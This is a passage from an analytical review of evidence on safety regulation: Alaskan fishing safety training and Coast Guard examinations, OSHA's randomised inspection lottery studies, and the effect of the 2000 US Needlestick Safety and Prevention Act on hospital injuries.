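Dzugan reports a 1995 study by Perkins that compared 114 people who died in Alaskan commercial fishing in 1991–94 with 227 identified survivors. Ten of the survivors had trained as drill conductors with AMSEA, and none of the dead had. If training and survival were unrelated, the probability of a split this uneven would be 0.034 by Fisher's exact test.

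That result rests on ten people, and if one of them had died, it would not have been significant at the 5 per cent level. Dzugan acknowledges that early courses attracted people who already cared about safety. The study also pooled four years in which both training and survival were increasing. Few people had trained in 1991, when many died, and many more had trained by 1994, when few died, so trained people would appear more often among the survivors even if the course had taught them nothing. The 114 deaths are ten more than Lincoln and Conway's table shows for the same years, so the two studies must have counted differently.

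A later estimate was weaker. In her unpublished 2006 doctoral dissertation, Jennifer Lincoln compared people who survived Alaskan sinkings between 1992 and 2004 with people who died in them. Survivors were 1.5 times as likely to have had safety training, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.9 to 2.4. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and also values that would make training very worthwhile. The study covered training from both AMSEA and a similar association in Seattle, so it does not directly repeat the 1995 test.

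At least 50 AMSEA drill conductors have told the association that the course helped them survive an emergency. Dzugan infers that training has saved several hundred lives nationwide, since each conductor also has crewmates. But these reports come only from survivors, so they omit people who died despite their training, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the 50 would have lived without the course. Training plausibly saves lives, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the equipment.

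### How quickly the skills faded

The Coast Guard did not require refresher courses, and some conductors' training was almost 20 years old by 2010. AMSEA and a University of Washington research centre tested how much people remembered, on a scale where 100 was the score at the end of the course. Newly trained people averaged 85.9 after one month and 86.6 after three. The average was 76 after 18 to 24 months, and 70.5 among people who had trained several years earlier.

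Scores appear to fall quickly at first, level off and then decline more slowly, with about half of the total 29.5-point loss coming in the first month. The study was unpublished when Dzugan described it, and he gives no sample sizes. The people tested after several years were a separate group, who may have taken a different course or started with different skills. Nobody has established how many points a person can lose before their chance of surviving is affected.

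Monthly drills should have kept these skills fresh, but only 6 to 7 per cent of the people tested reported having them. Dzugan cites another source in which 29 per cent of crews had a chance to practise. Drills are therefore less likely to account for much of the improvement in Alaska, unless crews practised far more often in the 1990s. An immersion suit, by contrast, can still work after years in its bag, provided someone maintains it and knows how to put it on.

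### Fewer sinkings nationwide

*Coast Guard* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, gives national figures from the Coast Guard. The figures exclude losses in port and deaths from causes such as illness.

| Yearly average | Boats lost | Deaths | Deaths per boat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–91 | 219 | 50 | 0.23 |
| 2011–20 | 43 | 22 | 0.51 |

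Losses fell by 80 per cent and deaths by 56 per cent, but the 1988 Act does not explain all of this improvement. Suits, rafts and beacons help only once a boat is in serious trouble, so they cannot explain why fewer boats sank. The pumps and alarms could have prevented some sinkings, but losses in Alaska stayed level in the years when these became compulsory. *Primary prevention of fishing vessel disasters* (Lucas, Kincl and colleagues, 2014) also argues that the Act dealt almost entirely with keeping people alive after a disaster, and so did not reduce the number of disasters in the 1990s.

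Changes in fisheries management probably contributed to the national decline. GAO cites two examples. A later reform lengthened the Alaskan crab season, and Atlantic scallop boats no longer faced a limit on trips in some areas and could carry part of their allowance into the next year. Lucas and Case (2017), in *Work-related mortality in the US fishing industry during 2000-2014*, found a notably large fall in the scallop fleet's death rate. They also found that severe weather contributed to 37 per cent of fatal boat disasters in 2010–14, so rules that let crews wait out a storm could prevent many such disasters.

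The fleet may also have shrunk. A 1991 estimate that Dzugan cites implies at least 110,000 fishing boats, while the Coast Guard estimated about 51,000 in 2021. If both were right, losses fell from about 2.0 to 0.8 per thousand boats, while deaths hardly changed, going from 0.45 to 0.43 per thousand. The two estimates may well use different definitions of a fishing boat, and GAO reported in 2017 that nobody knew the exact number of active boats. Without a better measure of exposure, the national figures cannot show how much safer fishing became.

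Deaths per boat lost rose mainly because the death count includes people who fell overboard or were injured on deck, with no boat lost. The rise therefore does not by itself show that survival gear failed. In Lucas and Case's national count for 2000–14, only about half of the 693 deaths occurred in boat disasters. Suppose the same was true of the 50 deaths a year in the 1980s, so that 25 people died in sinkings and 25 in other ways. If sinkings then fell by 80 per cent and nothing else changed, 5 people a year would die in sinkings and 25 in other ways. That is 30 deaths for about 44 lost boats, or 0.7 per boat, which is three times the old ratio even though each sinking would be as deadly as before.

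Differences in counting make the ratio even harder to interpret. Lincoln and Conway cite 108 fishing deaths a year nationally for 1982–87, more than twice the Coast Guard's average for 1982–91. With that figure, the ratio for the 1980s would be about 0.5, the same as in 2011–20. But the broader NIOSH count is also higher, at 38 deaths a year in 2010–14, and would raise the later ratio to about 0.9. The Alaskan case fatality rate avoids these problems because its numerator and denominator cover the same people.

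The 1988 Act required boats to carry flotation devices, but it did not require people on deck to wear them. Falls overboard killed 57 people in 2010–14, none of whom was wearing a flotation device.

### A later attempt to prevent sinkings

In 2006 the Coast Guard tried a more preventive approach with two Alaskan fleets that process and freeze fish at sea. Under an agreement with the owners, boats had to meet standards for stability, watertightness and the condition of the hull and machinery. Lucas and colleagues compared the rates of breakdowns, floods and fires on 37 boats before and after each one complied.

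The results were mixed. On the 17 freezer trawlers, the rate of all such incidents rose by 52 per cent, from 3.05 to 4.62 per thousand days at sea. The rate of serious incidents, in which the boat needed help to reach port, fell by 8 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 66 per cent to a rise of 146 per cent. On the 20 freezer longliners, which fish with long lines of baited hooks, the rate of all incidents fell by 11 per cent, but the interval for that change also included zero.

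The rate of serious incidents fell in both fleets, and Lucas and colleagues concluded from this that the programme had a positive effect. That conclusion seems too confident, because there were only 31 serious incidents in ten years and the study had no comparison group. Minor incidents increased on the trawlers, but changes in reporting may explain this. Owners reported 25 per cent of that fleet's known incidents to the Coast Guard in 2003 and 61 per cent in 2012. Better reporting could hide a real improvement, but the data do not establish one.

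### Dockside examinations

The Coast Guard Authorization Act of 2010 made dockside examinations compulsory for boats that work more than three nautical miles from shore, boats with more than 16 people aboard, and certain vessels that carry fish in the Aleutian trade. Congress first required an examination every two years, then changed this to every five, and gave the Coast Guard until October 2015 to complete the first round. An examiner from the Coast Guard or an approved private organisation checks the boat's documents and safety equipment, mainly for compliance with the older equipment rule. The examination does not cover the hull's condition or maintenance.

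About 25,000 boats need an examination, so examining each one every five years would take about 5,000 examinations a year. Examiners carried out about 5,900 a year in fiscal years 2018 to 2021, but that total includes voluntary examinations, early renewals and return visits, so some boats probably missed their compulsory examination.

Enforcement was confused. From October 2015, officers who boarded a boat that had not been examined were supposed to give a warning the first time and could record a violation after that. In 2019 Coast Guard officials decided to stop recording violations, because they read the law as requiring the Coast Guard to examine boats but not requiring owners to have them examined. They announced the change in a conference call but never cancelled the written guidance, and officers in at least one district were still recording violations in 2021. The Coast Guard did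 not issue a policy letter on the subject until May 2023.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the examinations save lives. GAO criticized the Coast Guard for not using its data to evaluate the programme. Programme officials took the long decline in losses and deaths since the 1980s as a sign of success, but that decline began well before the examinations became compulsory. A study would need about 16 years of data on each side of the change to detect a one-fifth fall from 22 deaths a year, according to the formula for counts in the first section.

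### Requirements that did not take effect

Between fiscal years 2011 and 2021, Congress enacted 22 main requirements for fishing boat safety. By 2022 the Coast Guard had fully implemented five of them and partly implemented 13. It had either not started or refused to implement the other four. Two of the five set construction standards for new boats and took effect directly under the statute. The other three concerned a communications plan, a progress report, and research and training grants. Many of the remaining 17 depended on the Coast Guard to write regulations.

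One of the four directly addressed the loss of skills. The 2010 Act required the person in charge of a boat to pass a training programme covering stability, navigation, firefighting and survival, and to take a refresher at least every five years. Coast Guard officials told GAO that they had taken no action on this requirement.

Another requirement would have addressed sinkings. Boats at least 25 years old accounted for almost 80 per cent of losses, and Congress told the Coast Guard to write special safety standards for those 50 feet or longer. The Coast Guard said it had no legal basis to do so because the standards were meant as an alternative to construction requirements that had never applied to old boats. GAO disagreed and recommended in November 2022 that the agency write the standards. Congress repealed the requirement the following month.

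Regulations for nine of the other requirements remained in draft for a decade. The Coast Guard proposed them in June 2016 in *Commercial Fishing Vessels* (2016). In the same month, it withdrew an older project that had considered rules on stability, watertightness and drills, to concentrate on the new one. It announced the withdrawal in *Commercial Fishing Industry Vessels* (2016). Officials said two executive orders on deregulation in 2017 then affected progress. In May 2025 they told GAO that the final rule would appear in April 2026. In June 2026 they said they had rescinded the project because of another executive order, which directed agencies to look for regulations that harm competition. By then, GAO reports, the Coast Guard had implemented four of the 16 requirements still outstanding after the repeal and had no timetable for the other 12.

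In the same month, the Coast Guard published safety advice after a clam boat capsized off Cape Cod in 2025, killing two people. MarineLink's *US Coast Guard Outlines Commercial Dredge Fishing Safety Risks, Recommendations* (2026) reports that the master had recently fitted new fishing gear and a new engine without having anyone check the boat's stability. The boat then lifted more than 1,000 pounds of rocks and clams high over one side. The investigators said a professional assessment might have revealed the danger. The boat was only 30 feet long, so the standards that Congress repealed in 2022 would not have covered it.

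## Workplace inspections: what randomised inspections show

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is much broader than a single-sector rule. It covers most US employees, though not miners or the self-employed. Its enforcement still provides the strongest causal evidence on safety inspections, because for more than a decade the government used a lottery to decide which of many dangerous workplaces to inspect. Nobody has tested steamboat or fishing boat inspections this way.

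The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces the detailed rules under the Act, such as requirements for machine guards and limits on exposure to hazardous chemicals. Together with state agencies, it oversees about 8 million workplaces but has the resources to visit fewer than 1 per cent of them. About half of its inspections respond to accidents, complaints or referrals. It plans the rest and aims them at places or industries with many injuries.

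This targeting makes simple comparisons misleading. Inspectors choose dangerous workplaces, so inspected workplaces have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look useless or harmful. A before-and-after comparison has the opposite bias, because unusually high injury rates tend to fall anyway (regression to the mean). Figures in Li and Singleton (2017), *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, show how large that effect can be. Workplaces above OSHA's cut-off for priority inspection had 19.1 injury cases per 100 full-time workers in the year that qualified them, and 9.5 four years later. OSHA had made planned inspections at only 30 per cent of them in between. Even if those inspections had prevented every later injury at the workplaces visited, they could not have halved the average.

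### How the programme chose workplaces

OSHA ran the Site-Specific Targeting programme from 1999 to 2014. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) analysed the part that allocated inspections at random. Each year until 2011, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, generally with at least 40 employees, about their injuries in the previous calendar year. It calculated two rates per 100 full-time workers. One counted only injuries and illnesses that kept someone off work ("days-away injuries" below). The other, the DART rate (days away, restricted or transferred), also counted those that put someone on lighter duties or in another job.

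About 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates went on a primary list, and about 7,000 with the next highest went on a secondary list. In 2008, for example, a workplace went on the primary list if it had at least 11 DART cases or 9 days-away injuries per 100 workers. Over the decade, DART rates averaged 12.8 on the primary lists and 7.0 on the secondary lists, compared with 2.3 across the private sector.

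OSHA's 81 area offices often could not inspect every workplace on their primary list. Johnson and colleagues explain that an office in this position entered the number of inspections it could manage into software, which drew that many workplaces at random. An office that finished its primary list did the same with its secondary list.

The inspector arrived unannounced, told the managers that their injury rate was relatively high, and walked through the site looking for hazards. The inspector then met the managers, and sometimes employees, to discuss violations and the strengths and weaknesses of the site's safety arrangements. A visit could take three hours or four weeks. If the inspector found violations, OSHA issued a citation a few weeks later, usually with a fine, which it often reduced if the employer fixed the problem immediately. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection led on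 average to about five citations and $6,156 in penalties, in 2009 dollars.

OSHA also sent warning letters to workplaces with high injury rates, including those on both lists. The lottery therefore measures only what an inspection adds to the effects of the Act, the letter and the general threat of a visit.

### The California study

The first well-known estimate came from California, which runs its own inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent more. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or the firm's chances of survival.

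The uncertainty was considerable, with 95 per cent intervals of about 2 to 16 per cent for the fall in injuries and 8 to 40 per cent for the fall in costs. These percentages are converted from the published intervals, which appear to be in logarithms, since the midpoint for injuries, −0.099, corresponds to a fall of 9.4 per cent. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that the average remaining injury cost about 18 per cent less than before, so inspections may have prevented serious injuries more often than minor ones.

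California chose the 409 inspected workplaces at random, but the study was not a true experiment. According to the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review named after the article, the researchers did not have the list from which the state had drawn the workplaces, so they could not compare them with those that were not chosen. They instead used a comparison group of single-site firms in the same industry and region, with at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. Inspectors had some discretion over whether to visit a chosen firm, so this group could include firms that the state had chosen but not inspected. The reviewers rated the causal evidence as moderate and were reassured that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

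The study's main strength is its data, which came from workers' compensation claims and not from reports that employers made to the safety regulator.

### One federal lottery, three estimates

For the federal programme, the researchers did have the lists, so they could compare workplaces that were and were not selected in the same draw, in the 29 states where OSHA enforces the law directly. In the final data, 6,977 workplaces were assigned to inspection and 9,164 were not, with a workplace counted again each time it entered a new year's lottery. About 15 per cent had no injury data afterwards, but the share was almost the same in both groups, so missing data are unlikely to have biased the comparison.

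They also guarded against choosing a statistical method because it gave the answer they wanted. Before looking at which workplaces OSHA had actually assigned for inspection, they simulated 500 random assignments with the data and tested several methods on them. Simulated inspections cannot prevent injuries, so a good method should produce an estimated effect close to zero. They chose the method that did this most reliably and posted their plan publicly in 2015.

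Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the work, reported in a summary of the early results that assignment to an inspection reduced days-away injuries by 3 per cent over the year of the lottery and the next three years. This intention-to-treat effect had a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For workplaces that OSHA actually inspected, the foundation reported a reduction of 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries. The 2023 article reports that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9 per cent.

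Most of the difference between these figures comes from how each one counts workplaces that did not get what the lottery assigned them. Some workplaces assigned an inspection never had one, and many that were not assigned one were inspected later, often because they entered another year's lottery. The appendix by Johnson and colleagues shows the share of workplaces with at least one inspection under the programme by the end of each calendar year.

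| Years after the lottery | Assigned | Not assigned | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% | 18 |
| 1 | 73% | 6% | 67 |
| 2 | 76% | 17% | 59 |
| 3 | 78% | 24% | 54 |
| 4 | 78% | 28% | 50 |

Suppose an inspection cuts injuries by a proportion e, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares inspected among assigned and unassigned workplaces. Injuries then fall by p₁e in the first group and by p₀e in the second. The lottery shows only the difference:

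intention-to-treat effect = (p₁ − p₀) × e, so e = intention-to-treat effect / (p₁ − p₀)

Arnold Ventures divided 3 per cent by about 0.80, the share of assigned workplaces that were inspected, which gives just under 4 per cent. This assumes OSHA inspected none of the unassigned workplaces, and the foundation calls the figure conservative. Dividing instead by the difference in inspection rates between the two groups at the end of the fourth year gives 3 / (0.78 − 0.28) = 6 per cent.

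Even this division is inexact, because an inspection cannot prevent injuries that happened before it. If protection begins in the calendar year after an inspection and then lasts, the gap in protection over the four years of the early analysis was 0, 18, 67 and 59 percentage points, an average of 36. Dividing 3 per cent by 0.36 gives an effect of about 8 per cent. If protection instead begins at the start of the year of the inspection, the average gap is about 50 points and the effect is again 6 per cent. Inspections took place throughout the year, so under these assumptions the true effect lies between about 6 and 8 per cent.

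Most of the difference between the 3 and 9 per cent estimates therefore comes from how each defines the effect. The rest may come from the extra year of data in the published analysis and from other differences between the estimates. The 3 per cent figure is the estimated effect of OSHA putting a workplace on its inspection schedule. For the effect of an inspection itself, 9 per cent is the better estimate, at least for workplaces where the lottery decided whether one took place.

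The correction leaves the result no more certain, because dividing by a fixed gap enlarges the estimate and its standard error by the same factor. An effect with a p-value of 0.07 keeps that p-value. From the early figures, a 95 per cent interval for the intention-to-treat effect would run from roughly zero to 6 per cent.

Conversable Economist's blog post *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that an inspection yields about $125,000 in social benefit, roughly 35 times what it costs OSHA. They value each serious injury at $53,529, including medical care, lost wages and lost work at home. The comparison leaves out what employers spend on fixing hazards, so it does not show that benefits are anywhere near 35 times total costs. Even at the lower estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented, the benefit would be about $43,000, against an average cost to OSHA of about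 $3,400.

### A comparison at the cut-off

Li and Singleton studied the same programme but used a regression discontinuity, comparing workplaces just above the cut-off for the primary list with those just below it. OSHA was much more likely to inspect those just above. Employers reported their injuries before OSHA set the year's cut-offs, so it was hard for them to report a number just low enough to stay off the list. Li and Singleton also found no unusual cluster of workplaces just below the cut-off.

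Li and Singleton matched each workplace's injury rate with its rate four years later. For example, OSHA used injuries from 2002 to select inspections for April 2004 to August 2005, and they measured the outcome in 2006. Their data contained 154,808 such pairs. At the cut-off, the chance of a planned inspection jumped by 22.7 percentage points. They divided the drop in injuries there by this jump, as one divides by the gap in the lottery.

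An inspection reduced the DART rate by about 1.6 cases per 100 workers, or 20 per cent of the average near the cut-off, which was about eight. Controlling for industry, state, year and union activity raised the estimate to 1.8. The uncorrected difference at the cut-off was only about 0.4 cases, and the division multiplied that difference, along with any error in it, by more than four. Li and Singleton estimated that their matching found only 83 per cent of inspections. If it missed the same proportion on both sides of the cut-off, the true effect would be nearer 17 per cent.

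Other results from the same data give reasons for caution. The effects on all recorded injuries and on days-away injuries were smaller and not statistically significant, although the lottery studies did find an effect on days-away injuries. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections made some injuries less severe, so that they still needed medical treatment but not a change of duties. That would reduce the DART rate without reducing the total, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this explanation.

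The results by industry are also unstable. The estimated change in the DART rate was −1.05 in manufacturing, +0.63 in health services and −0.12 elsewhere, none of them significant. All three show less improvement than the estimate for the whole sample, which could not happen if they were precise estimates from the same workplaces near the cut-off. When Li and Singleton changed the range of workplaces and the shape of the fitted curve, the overall estimate still showed a fall, but its size varied from 1.1 to 2.7 cases per 100 workers. The evidence that injuries fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fell by exactly 20 per cent.

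### How long the effect lasts

Li and Singleton found that the effect had disappeared one and two years later, when the estimates were small and pointed towards slightly more injuries. The 2023 lottery analysis, by contrast, estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer injuries over five years. Both patterns are plausible, because a machine guard can protect people for years, but managers who become more careful after an inspection may gradually relax.

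The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Li and Singleton found the effect in the first calendar year after the inspection round, but a round could last well over a year. In their example, the injuries of 2006 happened between 4 and 33 months after the inspections, so their results are compatible with two years or more of protection for some workplaces. They also warn that the later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a wide range of effects.

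A short, strong effect would also fit the lottery's early result. Suppose an inspection reduces injuries only in the following calendar year. Of the assigned workplaces, 18 per cent had their first inspection in the year of the lottery, 55 per cent in the next year and 3 per cent in the year after that. For the unassigned group, the figures were 0, 6 and 11 per cent. The gap between the two groups in the share of workplaces protected was therefore 0, 18, 49 and −8 percentage points over the four years, an average of about 15. It is negative in the last year because more of the unassigned workplaces had been inspected the year before. To produce an average fall of 3 per cent, each inspection would have to cut injuries by about 20 per cent (3 / 0.15) for one year.

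That closely matches Li and Singleton's estimate, partly by luck, since they counted a wider class of injuries at a narrower set of workplaces. But the match shows that an average over several years cannot distinguish a lasting fall of 6 to 8 per cent from a fall of 20 per cent that disappears after a year.

This distinction affects how often to inspect. If 2.4 injuries are 9 per cent of the five-year total, a typical workplace in the lottery had about five serious injuries a year. A 20 per cent fall lasting one year would prevent about one of them, less than half the 2023 article's estimate for an inspection, and an inspector would need to return within a year or two to keep the rate down. There is fairly good evidence of an effect within the first two or three years, but only weak evidence that it lasts to the fifth.

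### The Labor Department's own evaluation

The Department of Labor also commissioned an experiment designed in advance, which found no significant effects. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) covered 2,520 workplaces. In one half of the study, OSHA was to send warning letters to 840 workplaces and none to a comparison group of 415. In the other half, it was to send both a letter and an inspector to 840 workplaces and neither to a comparison group of 425.

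| | Letter only | Letter and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| DART rate, control group | 6.52 | 6.39 |
| DART rate, treatment group | 6.46 | 5.92 |
| Estimated change | −0.8% | −7.4% |
| 95% interval | −17.8% to +16.1% | −24.7% to +9.9% |
| Later violation, control group | 73.5% | 65.1% |
| Later violation, treatment group | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The point estimate for inspections is close to those of the other studies, but its interval is so wide that it adds little evidence. About 73 per cent of the assigned workplaces and 7 per cent of the controls had an inspection under the programme. Dividing by this 66-point gap raises the estimated fall from 7.4 to about 11 per cent. Days-away injuries rose from 2.93 to 3.15 per 100 workers, which could also be chance.

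Missing data weakened the experiment. OSHA cancelled the annual injury survey that was to provide the results, so the evaluators had to rely on injury records that inspectors collected on follow-up visits. Through an administrative error, OSHA never scheduled these visits for 215 of the 425 control workplaces in the inspection half. Later injury rates were missing for 71 per cent of the 425 controls and 47 per cent of the treated workplaces, which left 125 controls for the comparison. Because the losses were so uneven, the two groups may no longer have been alike. The evaluators gave more weight to workplaces that resembled the missing ones, but this corrects only for differences they could observe.

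Another problem with the test of the letters was that OSHA listed most control workplaces on its website as recipients of the warning letter. Safety consultants and equipment sellers use that list to find customers, so the controls faced some of the outside pressure that the study was supposed to measure.

The evaluators calculated that, with the data that survived, the study was likely to detect an effect of inspections on the DART rate only if the effect was at least about 21 per cent. Before the data losses, the threshold was 12.5 per cent. The study would usually miss a fall of 3 or even 9 per cent, so its null result does not contradict the other studies.

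The evaluators also ran a regression discontinuity on 7,045 workplaces from a single survey year and again found no significant effect. Li and Singleton found a small and insignificant effect when they restricted their data to 2007, which suggests that their result depends on pooling many years.

### Whether injuries fell or only reports of them

All the federal studies use injuries that employers recorded themselves, and an inspection could change what they record. Employers may record more injuries after an inspector finds poor records, which would hide a real improvement, or fewer to avoid another visit, which would make safety appear to improve more than it did.

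Johnson and colleagues give several reasons to think the second problem is limited. OSHA audited a random sample of survey answers against employers' injury logs and found little misreporting. A Minnesota comparison with workers' compensation data found no systematic undercount in the survey. Their main outcome is injuries that lead to days away from work, which are harder to leave out than minor cases. They also checked their results after excluding workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping, about 7 per cent of the assigned group and 4 per cent of the others. These checks would be better at detecting injuries that employers recorded but left out of the survey than injuries they never recorded.

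Li and Singleton looked at workplaces that had another inspection within a year of the round. OSHA cited 0.32 per cent of those above the cut-off and 0.35 per cent of those below it for record-keeping violations. This is some evidence against widespread concealment, but only if inspectors would have noticed it.

One of their results could reflect under-recording rather than fewer injuries. Inspections increased the share of workplaces that reported no DART cases by about 11 percentage points, and did little for workplaces that still had very high rates. A small factory could reach zero by preventing the few injuries it would otherwise have had, or by no longer recording them. The California study is the best available evidence against under-recording, because an injured worker's claim for medical costs and lost pay does not depend on the employer's safety log. It found a fall similar in size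 to the one in the 2023 article. Workers can still be discouraged from claiming, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Choosing better workplaces to inspect

An inspection can prevent only the injuries that a workplace would otherwise have had, so its benefit depends heavily on where OSHA sends the inspector. The programme ranked workplaces by their injury rate in a single year, two years before the inspection, so a workplace could qualify because of one unlucky year, and a small workplace with a high rate could rank above a large one with many more injuries. An inspection that cuts injuries by 9 per cent prevents about seven a year at a plant with 1,000 workers and 8 injuries per 100 workers, but fewer than one at a plant with 50 workers and 14 injuries per 100.

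Johnson and colleagues estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had made the same number of inspections but chosen workplaces differently. Choosing them by their average number of serious injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme. The other two methods used machine learning, with information such as industry, size, age, location and past inspections. Ranking workplaces by predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many injuries as the actual programme, and ranking them by the predicted benefit of an inspection would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

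The researchers used half of the lottery sample to train two models. One predicted injuries and was trained only on workplaces that OSHA had not assigned to inspection. The other predicted the benefit of assignment by finding which kinds of workplace showed the largest difference in injuries between those assigned and those not assigned. The researchers then tested both ways of choosing workplaces on the other half of the sample and repeated the process with 250 random splits. In a stricter test, they trained the models only on the 2001–06 lists and applied them to the 2007–10 lists, as OSHA could have done at the time. Assignment to inspection led to 0.97 fewer injuries a year among workplaces with the highest predicted injuries and 0.66 fewer among those with the highest predicted benefit. The difference between the two could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the more complicated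 prediction worked better.

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the same researchers, puts the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. This estimate depends on applying results from the lottery to workplaces outside it. The researchers could check that the model predicted injuries about equally well in both groups, but they could not check the predicted benefits in the same way, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection.

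The simple four-year average captures most of the gain, and employers can understand it. Conversable Economist makes this point and also recommends keeping some randomness, so that firms cannot be sure of avoiding an inspection. Randomness also helps with evaluation, since nobody could have estimated these gains with much confidence without the original lottery. OSHA could use the better ranking to draw up its list and then choose workplaces from it at random.

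### Other workplaces and publicity

Inspections might also improve safety at workplaces that aren't inspected, if neighbouring managers hear about the fines. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) tested this with the federal lottery, using other workplaces in the same local labour market or postal code, and in either the same broad sector or the same detailed industry. Injuries fell slightly in all four groups, but none of the falls was statistically significant. If the effect is real, the main lottery studies slightly understate the benefit of inspections, because some of the unassigned workplaces were neighbours of inspected ones.

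Publicity seems to spread the effect of inspections much further. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a certain amount. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used that cut-off to estimate how other workplaces responded. After a press release, they complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

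The figure of 210 is based on violations, which measure compliance, so it does not mean that one press release prevents as many injuries as 210 inspections. Publicity also cannot replace inspectors, because OSHA has to find a serious violation before it can announce one. But it is plausible that a press release affects other workplaces more than an ordinary inspection affects its neighbours. Most managers probably never learn that OSHA has inspected a nearby factory, while a press release about a large fine reaches many of them at almost no extra cost.

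## Needlestick injuries: the United States Act of 2000

The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act of 2000 required American employers to give health workers needles with built-in protection wherever suitable ones existed. It was mainly an equipment rule, and OSHA enforces it as part of a wider standard on bloodborne infections at work. Recorded injuries in hospitals fell by roughly a quarter to two fifths after the Act, depending on the measure. Injuries did not fall in operating rooms, where surgeons hardly used the new needles, and this is some of the best evidence that the needles caused the overall fall.

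### How the injuries happen

A used needle can carry a patient's blood into anyone it pricks. *Impact of Needlestick Safety & Prevention Act (HR5178) on Hospital Worker Injury* (Phillips, 2012) puts the chance of infection from one contaminated injury at 6 to 30 per cent for hepatitis B, 0.5 per cent for hepatitis C and 0.3 per cent for HIV. In the late 1990s, workers in American hospitals had about 385,000 injuries a year from contaminated needles and other sharp instruments.

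Many injuries happen after a needle is used, when someone recaps it, carries it to a bin or leaves it in the bedding. Safety-engineered needles are meant to prevent these injuries. Once the needle leaves the patient, a sheath slides over it, a hinged cap closes on it or it retracts into the syringe, so nobody can touch the point. Some tasks need no needle. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration advised hospitals to stop using needles to connect intravenous lines, and by 2001 nurses' injuries from that source had disappeared, according to Jagger, Perry and colleagues (2008), in *The impact of U.S. policies to protect healthcare workers from bloodborne pathogens*.

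Infections had already fallen sharply before the Act. The number of health workers who caught hepatitis B at work fell from more than 17,000 in 1983 to 400 in 1995, after a vaccine became available. The authorities documented 54 cases of HIV infection at work up to 1997 and three in the following decade, when better drugs made patients less infectious and protected staff after an injury. Studies of the Act therefore count injuries, and nobody has shown directly how many infections it prevented.

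### What the Act required

OSHA had regulated exposure to infected blood since 1991. The *Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (2000) ordered the agency to make its standard more specific. Employers must review the available devices every year and document that they have considered and adopted appropriate ones. They must log each injury from a contaminated sharp, recording the type and brand of device, the department and how the injury happened. They must also ask non-managerial staff who care for patients to help choose the devices.

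The Act defined a safer device as one with a built-in feature that "effectively reduces the risk", and left the design to manufacturers. Under OSHA's rules, an employer may keep conventional needles if no suitable alternative is on the market or if the alternative would endanger patients or staff, but not just because the alternative costs more.

California passed the first state law of this kind in September 1998, and sixteen more states had followed by November 2000. *State-by-State Provisions of State Needle Safety Legislation* (2002) shows that these laws varied widely. New Jersey required health facilities to use only protected needles where approved ones were available, while Iowa merely ordered a study. In November 1999 OSHA also authorized its inspectors to cite employers who failed to provide safer devices. The Act therefore wrote into federal law a duty that many hospitals already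 had.

Between 2001 and 2007 OSHA issued 144 citations for failure to use safer devices, with fines totalling $389,800, or about $2,700 each. Jagger and colleagues write that hospitals took such penalties very seriously, because citations are public and can damage a hospital's reputation. Before the Act, protected needles had 25 per cent of the market or less in most categories after a decade of voluntary adoption, but within three years of the Act they were the predominant type.

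### The fall in injuries

The main study is *Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (Phillips, Conaway and Jagger, 2012), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It analysed 23,908 injuries from 85 hospitals in ten states between 1995 and 2005. The hospitals had volunteered their records to EPINet, a surveillance network then run from the University of Virginia. The researchers fitted a Poisson model that allowed the injury rate to change when the Act took effect, and estimated a fall of 38 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 41.

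Phillips's fuller report gives average rates of 4.00 injuries per 100 full-time-equivalent employees in 1995–2000 and 2.48 in 2001–05, also a fall of 38 per cent. It is safer to read this as an average over five years than as a drop in 2001, which is how the letter describes it. Injuries fell by 36 per cent per staffed bed and 43 per cent per admission. Adjusting for region, hospital type and population density gave estimates from 33 to 39 per cent.

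The published interval of 35 to 41 is too narrow. It accounts for little beyond chance variation in the number of injuries, which alone would give an interval of about 36 to 40 if every injury were independent. Differences between the hospitals that supplied data before and after the Act probably add much more uncertainty.

### Whether the Act caused it

In *Issues in understanding the impact of the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (2013), the same researchers and two colleagues found that injuries fell by more than a third per staff member, per bed and per admission, but acknowledged that their data could not demonstrate cause and effect. They also estimated that the country had over 100,000 fewer injuries a year and saved $69 million to $415 million in tests and follow-up care. Phillips's report shows that this estimate simply applies a 36 per cent fall to the old national total.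 The estimate also leaves out the higher price of the new needles.

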